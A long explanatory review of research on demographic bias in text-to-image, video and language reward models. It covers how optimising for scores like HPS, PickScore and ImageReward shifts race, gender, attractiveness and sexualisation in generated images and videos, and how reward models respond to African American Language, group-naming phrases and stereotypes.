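Optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned most non-White people in the pictures White, while more than 96% of White people stayed White. These are also the two reward models that ranked White people highest in the matched pictures. Both ranked Asian people lowest, and Asian people were the group most often turned White.

The averages give the 78 Latino pictures as much weight as the 461 Black ones. Counting every picture equally gives similar figures of 88% for HPS, 79% for ImageReward and 35% for CLIP. The Latino column is the least reliable, because a third of those pictures became White even under the fine-detail control. Some of them probably started close to the boundary between the two labels. The change from Black to White is easier to interpret, since the control produced it in only 10.4% of cases.

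HPS and ImageReward are built on different networks, CLIP and BLIP, so a quirk of CLIP can't fully explain why they behave similarly. Both rely on hired annotators and prompts from DiffusionDB, and their training pictures come partly from Stable Diffusion. The audit doesn't test whether any of these shared sources is the cause.

### Whether any optimisation would have done the same

Because the starting noise was unusual, any optimisation might have pulled the pictures back to the generator's default, as an earlier section warned. The fine-detail control tests this. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and estimates how many high-frequency components in each block are large enough to matter. The main paper describes a reward for more fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards less. The discrepancy matters little here because the team ran the control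 in both directions.

If optimisation pulled pictures back to a White default, the share of White people should rise under every reward. The figures below show the make-up of all 1,800 pictures after optimisation, computed from the label changes that Abdel Magid and colleagues report. Before optimisation, 62% showed White people and 48.5% showed women.

| Reward | White, score raised | White, score lowered | Women, score raised | Women, score lowered |
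|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 95% | 52% | 47% | 40% |
| ImageReward | 90% | 63% | 35% | 48% |
| CLIP | 67% | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| PickScore | 54% | 63% | 49% | 43% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 44% | 66% | 48% | 43% |
| Fine-detail control | 61% | 62% | 46% | 48% |

The control left the share of White people almost unchanged, but its reward concerns only texture, so it may have altered the pictures too little to trigger a return to the default. Optimising for PickScore and the aesthetics predictor altered them enough to change the label of 22% and 36% of the White starting pictures, respectively, and the share of White people fell. Lowering the HPS score changed the label of 31% of White people, compared with 1% when the score was raised. A general pull towards the default can't explain results that depend this much on the reward and its direction.

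Optimisation could still have changed the person's race without any racial preference in the reward. The starting pictures came out of 400 rounds of searching and may have looked odd. HPS and ImageReward both reward quality and a good fit to the prompt, so the easiest way to improve an odd picture of a doctor may be to move towards the doctor that the generator draws best, who may be White. The matched pictures count against this explanation, because HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest there, without any search. Repeating the experiment with a generator whose usual doctor is Black would be a stronger test.

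The same figures show that a small gap in scores doesn't reliably predict what optimisation does to the picture. PickScore slightly favoured White people in the matched pictures, yet the share of people labelled Black rose from 26% to 35% when the generator was optimised for it. Human-preference rewards therefore don't all push towards White subjects. Optimisation can also change features that don't differ between the matched pictures, such as lighting or clothes.

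### Changes of gender

Optimising images for ImageReward turned 38.6% of the women pictured into men and 9.6% of the men into women. Optimising for CLIP turned 25.8% of women into men and 13.4% of men into women. The fine-detail control, which used no learned reward, also moved pictures slightly towards men, turning 8.8% of women into men and 3.1% of men into women. When the team reversed the ImageReward and CLIP rewards, the share of women stayed close to its starting value, which suggests that these two rewards caused most of the shift seen with them.

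HPS, PickScore and the aesthetics predictor showed the opposite pattern in this experiment. Raising their scores left the share of women at 47% to 49%, while lowering the scores reduced it to between 40% and 43%.

These totals combine 15 occupations, including nurse, secretary, pilot and firefighter, so they can't show whether the pictures for each job moved in the direction of that job's score gap. If optimisation turned male nurses into women and female pilots into men, the two changes would partly cancel out in the totals.

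### Sexualised pictures under PickScore

Apart from the rise in Black subjects, PickScore changed the balance of race and gender little more than the control did, but it sexualised the people in the pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured this with prompts that named the person's gender and often their race, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts covered 35 everyday situations, including holding a book, eating a pizza and standing next to a fire hydrant, and none asked for nudity.

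The team used two measures. A classifier sorted each picture into four levels, from neutral to high, and any picture above neutral counted as "not safe for work" (NSFW). A second program divided the visible person into body skin, face, clothing and hair, and computed

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair).

Optimising with PickScore raised the share of NSFW pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some runs, successive rounds removed the person's clothes or moved them into a sexualised pose. The largest increase, 25 points, was with the generator PixArt-α. ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor also raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men on another generator, SD-Turbo, but PickScore had the largest overall effect.

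Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that an NSFW classifier can itself be biased, for example by flagging a woman in clothes that it would accept on a man. The skin measure counts pixels and doesn't depend on such a judgement, but it found a similar gap. The prompts specified each person's gender, so the result doesn't depend on a classifier guessing it correctly.

The most likely source of this bias is PickScore's training data, the choices of anonymous users of a public app, although the audit didn't include retraining the model to check. If many of those users chose the more sexualised of two pictures of women, a model fitted to their choices would score such pictures higher even for a prompt about a bicycle. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. ImageReward's annotators, by contrast, had to rate each picture for harmlessness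 before ranking it.

Under an evaluation that reports only the average PickScore, the added nudity would count as an improvement. Users would also be more likely to get an unusable picture when they ask for a woman with a book than when they ask for a man with a book.

### Attractive faces, and an audit that includes HPSv3

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested older reward models alongside HPSv3, the newer VLM-based model that the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues doesn't cover. They used a face editor on 100 celebrity portraits to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" and "attractive". They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

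| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation with another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with score for every preference model except ImageReward. It wasn't among the five strongest correlates for plain CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor, which suggests that the effect comes from training on human preferences. Editing the images may have changed other things along with attractiveness, so Mannering and colleagues also ran HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. The correlation was 0.35 in both, so rated beauty accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. They left out the other preference models because those were trained mainly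 on generated pictures.

People show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues showed 47 participants sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

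A preference for attractiveness can change the demographics of the people pictured. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO for 50 rounds with HPSv2.1 on 300 faces, using prompts for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. The perceived gender changed from male to female in 61 pictures and from female to male in 3. Almost every face whose age category changed became younger. The gender shift agrees with the comparison of raised and lowered HPS scores above, in which women were preserved more often when the score rose. All 300 faces were labelled White before and after optimisation, so the experiment can't confirm or contradict the racial shift.

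Optimising for the reward could also override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α at first generated faces with a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of optimisation with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 over the same rounds, although the pictures fitted the prompt less well.

One pair of faces from this study also shows why reward models are hard to compare in the ReNO experiments. HPSv2.1 scored an attractive face 0.04 higher than an unattractive one, and PickScore scored it 0.49 higher. ReNO multiplies HPS scores by 5 and PickScore scores by 0.05, so the gap between the two faces would become about 0.20 under HPS and 0.02 under PickScore. ReNO also limits the size of each step, which may even out some of this difference. PickScore's weaker effect on race could still partly reflect how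 little its scores counted. But this can't be the full explanation, because optimising for PickScore was enough to undress people in the images.

### Skin tone and the choice among four pictures

Xu partly checked the racial results by changing only the lightness of the skin. Xu scored the edited pictures, and also simulated best-of-four selection to measure how far it shifted skin tone compared with a random choice. Skin tone was measured as an angle that dermatologists use for skin lightness, and 26 degrees is about one step on the common six-step classification of skin types.

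| Reward model | Shift on generated faces | Shift on photographs of real people |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 26.1° darker | None detected |
| HPSv2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| ImageReward | None detected | None detected |

The shifts on generated faces fit the ReNO results for the aesthetics predictor and PickScore, both of which reduced the share of White people, but not the results for HPS or ImageReward. On generated faces HPSv2 selected darker skin, yet optimising with HPS made almost everyone White. ImageReward, which showed no detectable preference for lighter or darker skin, did nearly the same. Skin lightness alone can't explain these two results. Other possible explanations are face shape, hair and the way the generator draws a typical doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against using skin tone as a stand-in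 for race because estimates of it depended heavily on the lighting and ignored features such as hair.

HPSv2's preference on generated faces reversed on real photographs, which is another reason not to rely on generated faces alone. The ReNO experiments use only generated pictures. These are the right material for predicting what a reward does to a generator, but they provide little evidence of how the same reward model would filter a collection of photographs for training.

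No audit described here has repeated the full experiment of Abdel Magid and colleagues with different starting pictures and an independent classifier. There is evidence that HPSv3 scores attractive faces higher, but there is no ranking by race comparable to the one for HPS.

### From noise to weights

The ReNO experiments show which changes a generator can make to raise a reward, but not how far fine-tuning with that reward would shift its output. The finding that 86% of the Black people pictured became White under HPS therefore isn't an estimate of what training would do. The effect of training depends on β, the base model's usual mix of people and the score gaps among its ordinary pictures, whereas the audit started from rare pictures and had no KL penalty. ReNO also follows the reward's gradient directly, while GRPO uses only the scores of finished pictures and so can't find every change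 that the gradient would lead to.

Fine-tuning could do more damage than ReNO because it changes every later picture, not just one. Abdel Magid and colleagues left fine-tuning for future work. They also note that one-step generators, which learn to imitate slower ones, have biases of their own.

Mannering and colleagues did change the weights, by fine-tuning a small generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. They drew 1,000 faces from the same noise before and after, and labelled them with a classifier trained on a racially balanced dataset of faces, whereas the other audit used CLIP averages. The faces became younger and more feminine, and people who weren't White often became White. The study has no control reward, so part of the change could have come from a general loss of diversity, which would favour the generator's most common type of face. PickScore had no such racial effect in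 the ReNO experiments, and the difference may also come from Mannering's generator, which draws only faces and takes no prompt.

According to *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, training with DPO or GRPO can also amplify the demographic bias of CLIP-based rewards and narrow the range of people who appear in the pictures. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one video generator with different image reward models to see what effect the choice of reward had.

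## One pipeline followed from preference data to video generator

The fine-tuning was the last stage of a longer study by Cai and colleagues, who also examined the human choices behind the reward models and the scores those models give. Their results therefore cover gender and ethnicity at every stage, from the raters to the finished videos. Cai and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 and call its prompts and measures VideoBiasEval.

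Each prompt describes someone doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, driving or praying, that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group. In 42 prompts the subject is only "a person", and another 294 specify one of seven ethnic groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Each generator makes ten videos per prompt, for a total of 420 videos of the first kind and 2,940 of the second.

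The study counts ethnic groups in the first set, and men and women in the second. When a prompt names no group, these generators depict mostly White people, so a gender count from the first set would mostly describe White people. The gender score for videos is the gender proportion score introduced earlier, so 0.80 means 90% of the people are men.

### What the raters chose

In HPDv2, raters preferred the man for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable man-woman pairs and the woman for 7, according to a preprint by Cai and colleagues. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18 verbs and the man for 5.

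The two datasets lean slightly in opposite directions. If each verb were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 5 about 21% of the time. Each verb counts once, regardless of how many pairs it has. The 42 verbs cover well under a tenth of HPDv2, and HPSv2.0 was trained on the rest too.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. White people make up 43% of the people in the HPDv2 figures and 40% in the Pick-a-Pic figures, and Cai and colleagues call this a strong preference. Indian people make up 20% and 13%, and Southeast Asian people 1.4% and 0.2%. The paper doesn't compare these shares with those among rejected pictures, so the generators may simply have drawn White people that often.

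### Which pictures the reward models scored higher

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues had the image generator FLUX draw 100 pictures for each combination of verb, ethnic group and gender. They scored each picture against a prompt that left out the gender, so a picture of an East Asian woman baking was scored against "An East Asian person is baking" plus the setting. They standardised the scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's. A gap of 0.6 means pictures of men scored 0.6 standard deviations higher.

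Plain CLIP had a gap of −0.07, a slight lean towards women. HPSv2.0, which Wu and colleagues trained on HPDv2, had a gap of +0.60 and favoured men in all seven groups, from +0.48 for East Asian people to +0.73 for Black people. PickScore had a gap of −0.12 and HPSv2.1 a gap of −0.10. HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 are versions of the same scorer, so a developer who upgraded would have gone from a strong preference for men to a slight preference for women, perhaps without knowing it.

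The gaps in HPSv2.0 and PickScore have the same sign as their raters' leans. Outsiders can't make this comparison for HPSv2.1 because its developers haven't released the dataset it learned from. Preference training clearly changed the scores only for HPSv2.0, whose gap differed from CLIP's by 0.68 in paired tests across the 42 verbs (p < 0.001). The gaps in PickScore and HPSv2.1 did not differ significantly from CLIP's (p = 0.41 and p = 0.62), although with 42 verbs the tests could have missed a difference of about 0.1.

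FLUX generated the pictures of men and women separately, so they are less closely matched than those in the counterfactual sets. For instance, FLUX may generate men with better lighting. But all four models scored the same pictures, so the difference between HPSv2.0 and the others must come from what each model responds to.

### Training the video generator

The generator in the main experiment is a fast copy of an open video generator, VideoCrafter2. The original takes about 50 steps to turn noise into a video, and the copy takes four to eight. Cai and colleagues trained the copy with a method from Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, which minimises

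loss = distillation loss − w × (sum of the reward model's scores for a few frames).

The distillation loss measures the difference between the copy's single jump from noise to video and the result of the original's small steps. Computing this loss already produces a rough finished video, so the method decodes some of the video's frames, scores them, and uses the gradient of the score to update the copy's weights. The method has no KL penalty. The distillation loss partly substitutes for one by keeping the copy close to VideoCrafter2, but it has no β to use in the earlier formulas.

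Li and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps and added a second reward that scores the whole video. Cai and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, with w set to 1 and one image reward model per run.

| Reward | Gap in the reward's scores (men − women, in standard deviations) | Gender score of the videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
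| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

The paper uses one name for the numbers in the two middle columns, but the first column gives a difference between average scores and the second gives a difference between shares of people. A rise from 0.60 to 0.91 across a row therefore doesn't show that a bias grew.

The training videos don't seem to explain the base model's 90%. Both VideoCrafter2 and the copy learned from WebVid-10M, a collection of web videos, and its clips that match the 42 verbs lean slightly towards women, with a gender score of −0.11. Cai and colleagues suspect the bias came from the image generator that supplied much of the video generator's network. *FAIRT2V* (2026) points instead to the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. For 16 occupations, the numbers for prompts that didn't specify a gender already leaned towards those for the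 male or the female version, and the generator uses these numbers at every denoising step.

### Reward models built to prefer one gender

PickScore, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 differ in many ways besides gender, so the runs in the table can't show that gender preferences changed the generator's output. A cleaner test uses the two reward models mentioned earlier, one trained on pairs that the man always wins and the other on pairs that the woman always wins. Cai and colleagues paired each FLUX picture of a man with every picture of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing. With 100 pictures of each gender for every combination of 42 verbs and seven groups, that makes 2.94 million pairs. Both datasets also include 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 that show no faces.

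The man-preferring reward model had a gap of +1.53, and the woman-preferring one −0.74. These gaps may be somewhat overstated, because the models were tested on the same pictures they were trained on. The videos are a separate test, in which the generator's gender score started at 0.80. Training with the man-preferring reward raised it to 0.96 (98% men), and training with the woman-preferring reward instead lowered it to 0.31 (65% men).

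This is the strongest causal evidence in the study. The two video runs also share the base model and the training method, so only the preference labels differ. Any drift from 200 more training steps alone should appear in both runs and cancel out in the comparison. The paper reports only one training run for each reward, but a gap of 33 percentage points is large for random seed variation. So preferences about gender can pass from labels to an image reward model, and from there into video.

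The base model's skew towards men was also persistent. Even after training with a reward that always favoured women, the generator depicted nearly two men for every woman, though longer training might have changed that.

The effect varied between activities. Exercising, rowing and cooking shifted strongly towards men under the man-preferring reward, while baking, sleeping and sweeping shifted strongly towards women under the woman-preferring one. Cai and colleagues also divided each change by the reward's gap for that verb, to see which activities changed most relative to the size of the gap. Sleeping, stretching and reading ranked near the top, though none is an obvious gender stereotype. The ranking is only approximate because the ratio becomes unstable when the gap is close to zero.

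### Whether a small gap explains a large shift

Training with HPSv2.0 amplified the base model's existing bias. Both the base model and the reward favoured men, and training raised the odds of generating a man from about 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

HPSv2.1 and PickScore had the opposite effect. The videos still showed more men than women, but the odds of a man fell roughly sixfold with HPSv2.1 and fourfold with PickScore. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the two rewards' slight preference for women, and conclude that a generator largely inherits the direction and size of its bias from the reward model. If so, a preference of about a tenth of a standard deviation had a large effect on the videos.

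That is possible. Training responds to the size of a reward's gap, not to how much it differs from CLIP's, so either reward could still be biased even though no difference from CLIP was found. The earlier calculations also show that a small gap can change a generator's output a lot if little constrains it. But the details don't fit this explanation well.

PickScore's gap differs between ethnic groups, and the generator's response doesn't follow it:

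| Group | PickScore's gap | Men in the videos before | Men after training with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | −0.35 | 93% | 86% |
| East Asian | −0.23 | 86% | 57% |
| White | +0.03 | 90% | 67% |
| Indian | +0.15 | 93% | 63% |

The share of men fell least in pictures of Latino people, where PickScore favoured women most strongly, and most in pictures of Indian people, where PickScore favoured men. Across all seven groups, the share of men tended to fall less where PickScore favoured women more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the generator simply inherited PickScore's bias. However, seven groups are too few to prove anything.

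HPSv2.1, with a gap of −0.10, also moved the generator further than the deliberately built reward model, which had a gap of −0.74. Differences in scale may partly explain this, because training uses raw scores, and a reward model whose raw scores vary more has a stronger effect on the generator for the same standardised gap. Scale can't explain the pattern within PickScore, however.

A more likely explanation is that HPSv2.1 and PickScore reward something that tends to appear with women in this generator's videos, and attractiveness is the obvious candidate. Both gave attractive faces higher scores in the tests by Mannering and colleagues, and optimising still pictures for HPSv2.1 turned far more men into women than women into men. A test that compares finished pictures of men and women could miss this preference, because FLUX may draw both as equally attractive. The gradient could still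 change a plain man into a glamorous woman if that is the easiest way to raise the score, but nobody has tested this explanation in video.

The extra training alone is unlikely to have caused most of the shift. The distillation loss pulls the generator towards VideoCrafter2, whose gender score is 0.76, so it is unlikely to have moved the generator's score to 0.23. Training with HPSv2.0 for the same number of steps also moved the score in the opposite direction. The study doesn't include a run without the reward, which would have shown how much of the shift came from the extra training.

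Training with the same reward model doesn't necessarily shift the gender score in the same direction. Li and colleagues trained the released T2V-Turbo model with the same HPSv2.1, and its gender score is 0.83, significantly higher than VideoCrafter2's 0.76, whereas the score fell steeply in the 200-step run. The longer training or the added video reward could account for the difference. In the other released pair that Cai and colleagues tested, InstructVideo, a generator tuned with HPSv2.0, scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for its base model, ModelScope. The increase is in the direction of HPSv2.0's preference, but it isn't significant.

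### What a neutral reward would do

Cai and colleagues chose not to build a neutral reward model, arguing that with a base model this skewed, a neutral reward "would merely reinforce existing imbalances". They didn't test the claim, and "reinforce" is too strong. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, a neutral reward leaves the base model's imbalance unchanged. The experiments with neutral reward filtering fit that prediction.

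The study's results don't suggest reinforcement either. Of the three existing reward models, only the two with gaps nearest zero reduced the skew. For the deliberately built pair, I drew a straight line between the two runs, plotting the log odds of a man against the reward's gap. On that line, a gap of zero corresponds to about 84% men, a little below the base model's 90%. This is only a guess, because the line rests on two points and an average gap of zero isn't the same as neutrality.

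### Steadier people from frame to frame

In a generated video, a face that looks like a woman's at the start may look like a man's two seconds later. Cai and colleagues measure consistency by labelling 16 frames of each video and calculating the share that match the majority label. If 14 of the 16 frames show a woman, the video scores 0.875.

| Reward | Gender: average score | Gender: same label in all frames | Ethnicity: average score | Ethnicity: same label in all frames |
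|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.976 | 88.5% | 0.890 | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.997 | 98.3% | 0.931 | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.990 | 94.4% | 0.963 | 83.3% |
| PickScore | 0.988 | 94.1% | 0.941 | 75.6% |

Every reward made both labels steadier. Cai and colleagues see a danger in this, because a stereotype is harder to recognise as a fault in a smooth, convincing video than in a flickering one. That is plausible, but the measure covers only the labels, not what viewers notice.

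The steadiness probably reflects picture quality more than bias. The base model is a poor copy. Li and colleagues report that it scored 52.7 for image quality on VBench, a standard test for video generators, against 67.2 for VideoCrafter2 and 72.5 for T2V-Turbo. Sharper faces are easier to label the same way 16 times in a row. Steadiness also rose under HPSv2.1 and PickScore, where the gender skew shrank, so a rise in steadiness doesn't show that a skew has grown.

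### Which ethnic groups were left

For ethnicity, the tables are a safer guide than the text around them. If the equal share counts only the groups that appeared, as suggested earlier, the reported deviations convert into whole numbers of videos that add up to 420 for every generator:

| Perceived group | Base model | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 374 | 364 | 390 | 371 |
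| Middle Eastern | 34 | 56 | 30 | 36 |
| East Asian | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Black | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Latino | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Indian or Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second table in the paper implies counts that differ by a few videos, which doesn't alter the picture.

Under HPSv2.0, the White share fell from 89% to 87%. This wasn't a gain in diversity, because the difference of ten videos is within the range of chance, and Black and East Asian people no longer appeared, while Middle Eastern people became more common. Under HPSv2.1, the White share rose to 93%, and Black and East Asian people were also absent. PickScore barely changed the mix.

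The paper's discussion credits HPSv2.1 with a better balance for White and Black people, but the counts show the opposite. The figure it gives for a fall in Latino representation is actually the change in the gender score for Latino people. It also describes T2V-Turbo as less dominated by White people than VideoCrafter2, but White people appear in 373 of T2V-Turbo's videos and 374 of VideoCrafter2's. From VideoCrafter2 to T2V-Turbo, the number of videos showing East Asian people fell from 21 to 3, while the number showing Middle Eastern people rose from 19 to 43.

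Only some of these changes match the reward models' scores. HPSv2.0 scored FLUX's pictures of Middle Eastern people highest, roughly half a standard deviation above those of White people, and Middle Eastern people became more common in the pictures after training with it. HPSv2.1 scored pictures of Latino people highest and pictures of White people slightly below average, but the generator trained on it drew no Latino people and more White people than before.

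### The conflict with the results for still images

In the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, optimising for HPS turned 89% of non-White people White. In the videos, one version of HPS slightly lowered the White share and the other raised it by four percentage points. These results conflict much less than they seem to.

*ReNO* uses HPSv2.1, and Abdel Magid and colleagues kept its default settings, so the video run with that version is probably the right comparison for their still images. The odds of showing a White person rose in both, by a factor of about 1.6 in the videos and about 12 in the still images.

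It isn't surprising that the videos changed less than the still images. At the start, 38% of the people in the still images weren't White, compared with 11% in the videos, so the videos had far fewer people who could change. Noise optimisation also uses 100 rounds to raise the score of a single picture, whereas the video generator had 200 training steps to change its output for every prompt. During those steps, the distillation loss kept the generator close to VideoCrafter2, which draws White people 89% of the time.

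The choice of race labels matters more than either paper acknowledges. Abdel Magid and colleagues used only Asian, Black, Latino and White, so their classifier has to put anyone who looks Middle Eastern into one of those four groups. If it labelled them all White, the White share of the videos would be 97% for the base model and PickScore, and 100% for HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1. Both versions of HPS would then remove everyone else, while PickScore would change almost nothing, much as in the still images. This is the extreme case, because the classifier might label some people who look Middle Eastern as Latino instead. Relabelling the videos with the four-group classifier would show how close these shares are to the actual ones.

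The two studies still disagree about how White and Asian people score. In the matched pictures, HPS ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. In FLUX's pictures, HPSv2.1 scored White people slightly below average and East Asian people slightly above it. Classifier errors can't explain the difference, because in both studies each person's group was known from how the picture was made. Differences in the pictures and prompts are the more likely cause. The matched sets isolate the person's appearance better, because FLUX generated each group's pictures separately, but FLUX's pictures show people doing something, which is closer to what users ask for than the bare faces in CausalFace.

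The matched pictures are better evidence of whom HPS scores higher when little else differs. Neither set of scores has reliably predicted what a particular generator will do after training, and the only safe way to find out so far is to train the generator and count who appears in its output.

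## Language reward models, dialect, named groups and whose opinions count

Most chatbot answers don't show a person, so an auditor can't measure bias by counting who appears in them. A language reward model can still be biased. Its scores may be less accurate when the user writes in a particular dialect, change when race or gender is mentioned, or be higher for stereotypes and some groups' opinions. Researchers have audited open reward models for all of these biases, but few have then trained a language model with the reward.

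### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules to translate the prompt and both answers from mainstream English into AAL, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher.

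All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On average, their accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from about 78% to 74%.

Some of the errors are more serious than a reader would guess from these percentages. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied the PIN "1234". Another reward model became too cautious in AAL. When the user asked where to have a sick dog put down, it favoured a sympathetic answer recommending a vet in the mainstream English version, but a flat refusal in the AAL version.

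The translation rules may have caused part of the drop. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of one set of rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model that does badly with any unusual spelling would also do worse on the translated texts. Adding an equal number of arbitrary misspellings to the mainstream versions would show how much of the drop is specific to AAL.

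The results are less consistent for texts written by people. All 17 reward models scored mainstream answers higher than rule-based translations of them into AAL. Mire and colleagues then used the models to score 2,365 texts that AAL speakers had written or spoken, along with mainstream versions by human translators. Six models favoured the mainstream versions, nine the AAL versions, and two showed no clear preference. Most of these texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt, which is far from their normal use. The claim that reward models generally mark down AAL therefore depends on the rule-based translations.

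Mire and colleagues also tested which dialect reward models favour in a reply. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored an answer in mainstream English above the same answer in AAL. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, training on these scores would push a language model towards replying in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues argue that this treats white speakers as the default, but users may not see it as a harm. In a study the paper cites, AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

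If language models reply to AAL users in mainstream English, the most useful accuracy test would pair AAL prompts with mainstream English answers. The main accuracy test used AAL translations of both, so it may overstate or understate the problem these users face.

A later audit, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found no consistent preference for either dialect. Elle gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream English and in AAL, each followed by the same correct answer. The answer scored higher after the mainstream version of algorithm problems, by 0.43 on average, but higher after the AAL version of planning problems, by 0.14. Every reward model favored mainstream English on some types of problem and AAL on others, and the effects were small.

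These gaps are differences between the scores the same answer gets under two different prompts, so, as explained earlier, they would not necessarily affect training. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues is more relevant to training because it checks whether dialect changes which answer to a prompt scores higher.

Elle also adapted Christian and colleagues' single-word test. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two sets of words also differ in meaning, so dialect alone may not explain the difference in scores. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect vocabulary.

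### Phrases that name a group

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested phrases that name a group outright, rather than dialect, which is only an indirect sign of who someone is. They trained reward models from seven base language models on public preference data, then added a phrase such as "I am a woman." to the start of a candidate answer.

In the first test, a reward model compared two copies of an answer that differed only in an added phrase. An unbiased model would choose each phrase about half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on votes from a Reddit legal advice forum chose "I am a woman" over "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" over "I am white" about 79% of the time.

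The second test added phrases to a better and a worse answer to see whether a phrase could outweigh the content. Without phrases, the same reward model picked the better answer 79% of the time. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell to 61%. On data from a human resources forum, a reward model picked the better answer 47% of the time, worse than chance, when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

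The direction of the racial bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data tended to score "I am black." higher than "I am white.", while those trained on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic tended to do the reverse. The Reddit models also gave higher scores with any of these phrases than with none. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such statements look out of place in Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the answers. That could explain why a model would score answers higher without a phrase, but it doesn't explain why it would favour one race over another.

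Before preference training, the seven base models preferred different phrases. Their preferences became similar after training on the same Reddit data, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the data. But Christian and colleagues found that differences between Llama and Gemma remained after both were trained on identical preference data. Both results can be right, because a model may learn a lot from votes on forum answers about people who introduce themselves, but little about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love".

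How this bias would affect users is unclear. A chatbot is unlikely to begin an answer with "I am a woman," and Kumar and colleagues use the phrases only to introduce a demographic cue in a controlled way. Users more commonly mention their own race or gender in the prompt. The audit by Demir and colleagues, described earlier, covers that case and found much subtler effects.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

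In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and studied five leading reward models in depth. Sixteen of the 27 were dedicated reward models. The other 11 were language models trained with methods such as DPO, and their probabilities can be converted into a reward.

The main stereotype test in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with possible continuations. The paper's example is about an Arab man from the Middle East. The stereotypical continuation says he is probably a terrorist, the anti-stereotypical one says he is a pacifist, and an unrelated one mentions a dog that wants a walk.

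The table shows how often Skywork-8B, one of the five leading reward models, scored the anti-stereotypical continuation above the stereotypical one. The percentages are converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
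| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Skywork-8B's total is near neutral because opposite skews offset each other, as in the earlier example of nurses and engineers. The model favours stereotypes about gender and professions and disfavours those about race and religion.

The other four leading models showed much the same split. All five favoured gender stereotypes and disfavoured religious ones, and four of the five followed the pattern for professions and race. The religion results are weak because there were only 78 pairs, and just one model's preference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

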